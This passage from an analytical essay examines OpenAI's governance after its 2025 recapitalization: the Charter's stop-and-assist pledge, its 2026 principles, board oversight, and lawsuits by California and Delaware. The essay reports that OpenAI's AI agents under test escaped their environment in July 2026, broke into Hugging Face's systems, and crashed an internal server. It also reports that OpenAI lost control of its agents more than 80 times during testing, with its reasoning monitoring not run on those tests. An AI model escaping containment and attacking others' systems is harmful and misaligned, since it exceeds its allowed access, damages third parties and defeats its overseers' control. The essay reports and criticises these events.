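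OpenAI answered that nothing essential had changed. Taylor wrote on the day of the closing that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit". OpenAI's page on its structure says the company's "mission and commercial success advance together". That may be true most of the time, but OpenAI wrote the stop-and-assist commitment for a case in which the two conflict.

The attorneys general relied more on their own willingness to act. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) promised that safety would come first, and Bonta said that his office would be "keeping a close eye on OpenAI". Jennings went further in the Financial Times, saying "we are not shy to go into the courtroom to benefit the public". After OpenAI's models hacked another company in July 2026, California sued and Delaware served an investigative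 subpoena, as Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. However, California sued under unfair-competition and nuisance law, which it could have used against a company with no charter.

### The word "safely"

In February 2026 critics accused OpenAI of deleting safety from its mission. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, had noticed that the nonprofit's latest tax return no longer contained the word "safely". In its returns for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI had described its mission as building AI "that safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the new return, it described the mission only as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

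The return covers 2024, the year before the recapitalization, but OpenAI filed it in late 2025, according to The Fletcher School, where Ebrahim teaches. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connected the deletion to the restructuring. OpenAI added "safely" only in the 2022 return, as Willison (2026) shows in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, so Gioino was wrong to report that every previous filing had contained the word. Returns before the 2022 one did refer to "safe AI technology", so the 2024 return was the first with no mention of safety.

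The nonprofit's certificate, not its tax return, legally defines OpenAI's mission. The certificate has contained the mission sentence since 2020, and that sentence has never included the word "safely". In the 2024 return, OpenAI replaced a looser description with this official sentence, a much less dramatic change than the headlines suggested. Willison notes that the tax authorities can use the statement in the return to judge whether a charity is sticking to its purpose.

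Ebrahim's underlying objection doesn't depend on the tax return. In an article that The Week (2026) republished, he wrote that it will be hard to hold the two organisations' boards accountable for safety because neither mission explicitly mentions it. He also doubted that directors who sit on both boards could oversee themselves.

The officials who would handle enforcement already treat safety as part of the mission. In describing the mission, the Delaware Department of Justice included the phrase "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology", which is not in the tax return's sentence. In September 2025, according to Obsolete, both attorneys general had told OpenAI's board that ensuring safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI’s charitable mission". Article III of the PBC's certificate also mentions safety explicitly, in the rule for directors.

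But that rule requires directors to consider only the mission, and the mission sentence sets no safety standard. A director could sincerely argue that releasing a risky model early benefits humanity because it brings new medicines sooner or prevents a less careful company from being first. Under the Charter, long-term safety is part of carrying out the mission, which makes this argument harder to defend. An attorney general trying to show that a reckless release had betrayed the mission would find much more support in the Charter than in the mission sentence alone.

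## 2026: new principles, a safety failure and action by the states

Six months after the closing, on 26 April 2026, OpenAI published a second list of principles. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) repeated the mission sentence and named five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It did not mention the Charter, and it left out the stop-and-assist commitment.

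### The new principles compared with the Charter

| Subject | The Charter (2018) | Altman (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | AGI that benefits all of humanity, with a definition of AGI | The same sentence, without the definition |
| Who builds AGI | Helping others build it would also fulfil the mission | Nothing |
| Power | Avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power" | Resist concentration, and settle key questions democratically |
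| Loyalty | Primary duty to humanity; minimise conflicts of interest | Nothing |
| Safety | Do the research and get other developers to adopt it | Alignment research, plus gradual release so that society can adapt |
| A rival close to AGI | Stop competing and assist | Nothing |
| Working with others | Cooperate with research and policy institutions | Expect periods of collaboration, including with other AGI developers |
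| OpenAI's own role | Be at the cutting edge | Build huge amounts of infrastructure and put AI in everyone's hands |
| Changes over time | The Charter will guide OpenAI throughout AGI's development | Principles will change, and OpenAI will explain why |

The principle of empowerment has no real counterpart in the Charter, which OpenAI wrote before it had customers. Altman wants users to have wide latitude, subject to a responsibility to minimise harm. The principle of universal prosperity is partly a defence of OpenAI's spending. Altman concedes that buying so much computing power on relatively small revenue looks weird, but argues it is needed to make AI cheap for everyone.

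In the Charter, OpenAI worries about a reckless race to AGI, whereas in the new principles Altman worries that a handful of companies will control superintelligence. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, connected Altman's concern to a post on his personal blog earlier that month, in which he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution was for no one to have the ring.

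The Charter's stop-and-assist commitment could give control of AGI to whichever project was ahead. Altman's view therefore gives OpenAI a principled reason to abandon the commitment, as well as a commercial one. The principled reason isn't conclusive, because the commitment applies only to a "value-aligned" project and leaves the terms open, so OpenAI could insist on wide access to the technology as a condition of its help.

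Of the new principles, resilience comes closest to stop-and-assist. Altman expects OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious alignment, safety or societal problems "before proceeding further with our work".

This is much weaker than the Charter's promise because it is only an expectation, it depends on an unsolved problem rather than a rival's lead, and OpenAI would return to its own work afterwards. But it is broader in some ways. OpenAI could collaborate with any developer without deciding that the developer shared its values. It could also cover a joint pause by several companies, which the Charter does not mention and which seems more realistic than one company withdrawing to help another.

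### Whether the new list replaced the Charter

Some press reports treated the new list as a replacement. Desmarais called it an update and wrote that OpenAI "will no longer step aside". *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise, 2026) also presented Altman as rewriting the company's principles.

They were right about what the new list omits, but OpenAI had not withdrawn the Charter. It was still on OpenAI's website in June, with the stop-and-assist commitment in it. Not For Private Gain (2026) found it there in September too, but saw "little public indication" of how OpenAI now regarded the commitment.

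In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its work "is guided by five core principles" and linked to Altman's list. Yet it had agreed with California that the Charter contains the principles the PBC "will use". The two lists mostly don't conflict. The exception is when a value-aligned, safety-conscious rival gets close to AGI, because only the Charter requires OpenAI to stop competing with it.

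Altman also promised to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". OpenAI has broken that promise if it has given up stop-and-assist, and if it hasn't, it could have corrected the press reports with a one-line statement. Most likely, OpenAI keeps the Charter online because it agreed to, but operates by the newer principles.

In an August interview cited by Not For Private Gain, Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he was even roughly right, other leading developers could already be inside the Charter's two-year window. OpenAI could answer that the commitment applies only to a project that gets there first, and that OpenAI is ahead.

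### How the safeguards worked

The best public evidence about the Safety and Security Committee is still Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman* about the two delays the committee had formally requested. OpenAI has disclosed little about when or why the committee requested them, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI gave up anything significant by delaying.

Taylor's testimony was less reassuring. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he said the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The coalition Not For Private Gain objected that this ignored the nonprofit's duty to oversee the PBC. The coalition may have read too much into his answer, since the question was about research staff. But Taylor chairs both boards, and he described the nonprofit's grantmaking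 without mentioning its oversight role.

Because the jury found only that Musk had sued too late, the trial settled nothing about the mission or the Charter.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face made the attack public.

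In September, lawyers at two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, wrote Not For Private Gain's assessment of how OpenAI had kept the restructuring agreements. They graded 20 terms. They found OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on another eight, mostly because they had no public evidence either way. They found it potentially noncompliant on three:

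- the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues
- the PBC's duty to give the Foundation staff and resources
- the requirement that most of the PBC's directors be independent

Decisions OpenAI made before the attack raised the doubts about the mission-only rule. On 27 June its responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. The company had not run its usual monitoring of the models' reasoning on those tests.

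These were plainly safety decisions, and in hindsight bad ones. It is harder to show that they broke the rule, because it binds directors rather than employees. The coalition did not know whether the committee took part in the decisions, or even whether anyone had told it about the earlier escapes. Employees can also make a reckless decision without thinking about shareholders.

After the attack, OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. In August the company announced new safeguards and paused some work on Astra, a forthcoming model that it thought might have critical hacking capabilities. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The pause suggests that OpenAI was willing to slow down for safety, at least briefly and under conditions it set itself.

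The coalition also compared two of OpenAI's safety policies. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to stop developing any model that reaches a critical level of capability in certain dangerous areas. In May 2026 it published a narrower Frontier Governance Framework, which omits that promise, to comply with California and European rules. California can fine OpenAI for breaking the newer framework. As with the Charter and the certificate of incorporation, the document that is easier to enforce does not include the promise to stop.

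The coalition graded OpenAI "compliant" on the Charter, but had worded that term as a duty to publish the document, which is easier than following it. The coalition could only ask OpenAI whether it still held to the stop-and-assist commitment and how it had prepared to carry it out.

The coalition also noted that OpenAI sometimes describes its mission as building AGI, and cited a job advertisement as an example. The difference matters because OpenAI's official mission could be achieved even if a rival built AGI.

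### A new director, a report card and a missing report

In the same assessment, the coalition complained that the OpenAI Foundation still lacked a second Foundation-only director. The Foundation appointed Christiano to that seat on 9 September. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. The Foundation linked the appointment to the commitments it had made during the reviews by the two attorneys general.

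Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was there when it published the Charter. *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (Jordan News, 2026) reports that he has warned of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control over AI, and has said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to make this risk acceptably low. He is therefore more likely than most directors to ask whether OpenAI should keep competing, but he has only one of eleven votes.

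He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, but he recuses himself there from all model evaluations and everything involving OpenAI. His work there is therefore unlikely to help the committee judge how close a rival is to AGI.

*OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the agreements, gave OpenAI credit for meeting "the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent", and suggested that Christiano's appointment was a public relations move. The report is probably by the EyesOnOpenAI campaign coalition. It mentions a letter its writers sent to Bonta in May 2026, and that month a member of EyesOnOpenAI publicly urged Bonta to "revisit his agreement with OpenAI", according to the Economic Security Project.

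In the Charter, OpenAI promises to "always diligently act to minimize conflicts of interest" that could compromise broad benefit. The Report Card alleges that about two months after the agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally held shares. It puts Altman's stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. Such holdings don't prove that anyone acted improperly, but they are difficult to reconcile with the Charter's promise.

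The campaigners' case on safety is weaker. They accuse OpenAI of removing safety from its mission, but they confuse the description in its tax return with the mission in its certificate. They also write that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but in their more detailed account the dissolutions took roughly two years, so some of this must have happened before the restructuring.

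OpenAI's first annual report on the mission, which should have settled some of these arguments, was due around 28 October 2026, a year after the recapitalization. It had not appeared when Not For Private Gain wrote its assessment in September. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published it since, and so whether it has answered the question about stop-and-assist.

### Delaware's subpoena and California's lawsuit

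Both states that had agreed to the restructuring investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Delaware's investigative subpoena, which Baker reported on 2 November, demands information and does not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

California went further, suing both the Foundation and the PBC in San Francisco on 16 November. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta's office opened an investigation in September and had served a subpoena by the start of October.

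The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, while assuring the public that it had both. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by answering subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

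California is suing under two general laws. Its unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and its public nuisance law lets the state ask a court to end a danger to the community. The state wants civil penalties and court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices. No charity law appears on the complaint's title page, and neither the memorandum nor the Charter appears in its opening summary.

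Bonta probably made this choice for practical reasons. He would need evidence of what the directors considered to prove a breach of the mission-only rule, but to prove deception or a nuisance he can concentrate on what OpenAI told people and what its agents did.

Even so, the lawsuit could help a later case under the memorandum. "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety," Bonta wrote in his newsletter, as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). If the state's lawyers find documents showing that the directors did this to benefit shareholders, they will have evidence of a breach of the mission-only rule.

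The accusation of stonewalling also casts doubt on whether the memorandum is effective. If the complaint is accurate, California did not get a full list of the incidents from either its subpoenas or the quarterly meetings it had secured.

CyberScoop asked OpenAI for comment on the lawsuit, but *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) does not report a reply. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a potential loss-of-control "warning shot". According to the Report Card, it had also written to California's governor in favour of stronger safety rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits.

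### The planned share listing

AP (2026) reported on 9 June that OpenAI had filed preliminary paperwork that would let it become a publicly traded company. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) described the filing as confidential and put the company's valuation at $852 billion.

A listing would not by itself change the Foundation's Class N shares. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more of them or to create another class of shares that can vote on directors. Not For Private Gain identified no amendment to the certificate by September. It called for OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing, and to publish any approval the Foundation gave.

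Selling new shares would weaken the Foundation even if the Class N rights stayed the same. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. The coalition calculated that if all of that went into new shares, the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22.3%. If every share carries one vote, removing PBC directors against the Foundation's wishes would have required the votes of about 90% of the other shareholders' shares at the closing, and would require about 86% after the March sale. A listing that issued more shares would lower that percentage further.

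Going public might also force OpenAI to state its position on the Charter. Before selling shares to the public, an American company must publish a prospectus describing the main risks to investors. If OpenAI still considers itself committed to stop-and-assist, it would probably have to disclose that in the prospectus.
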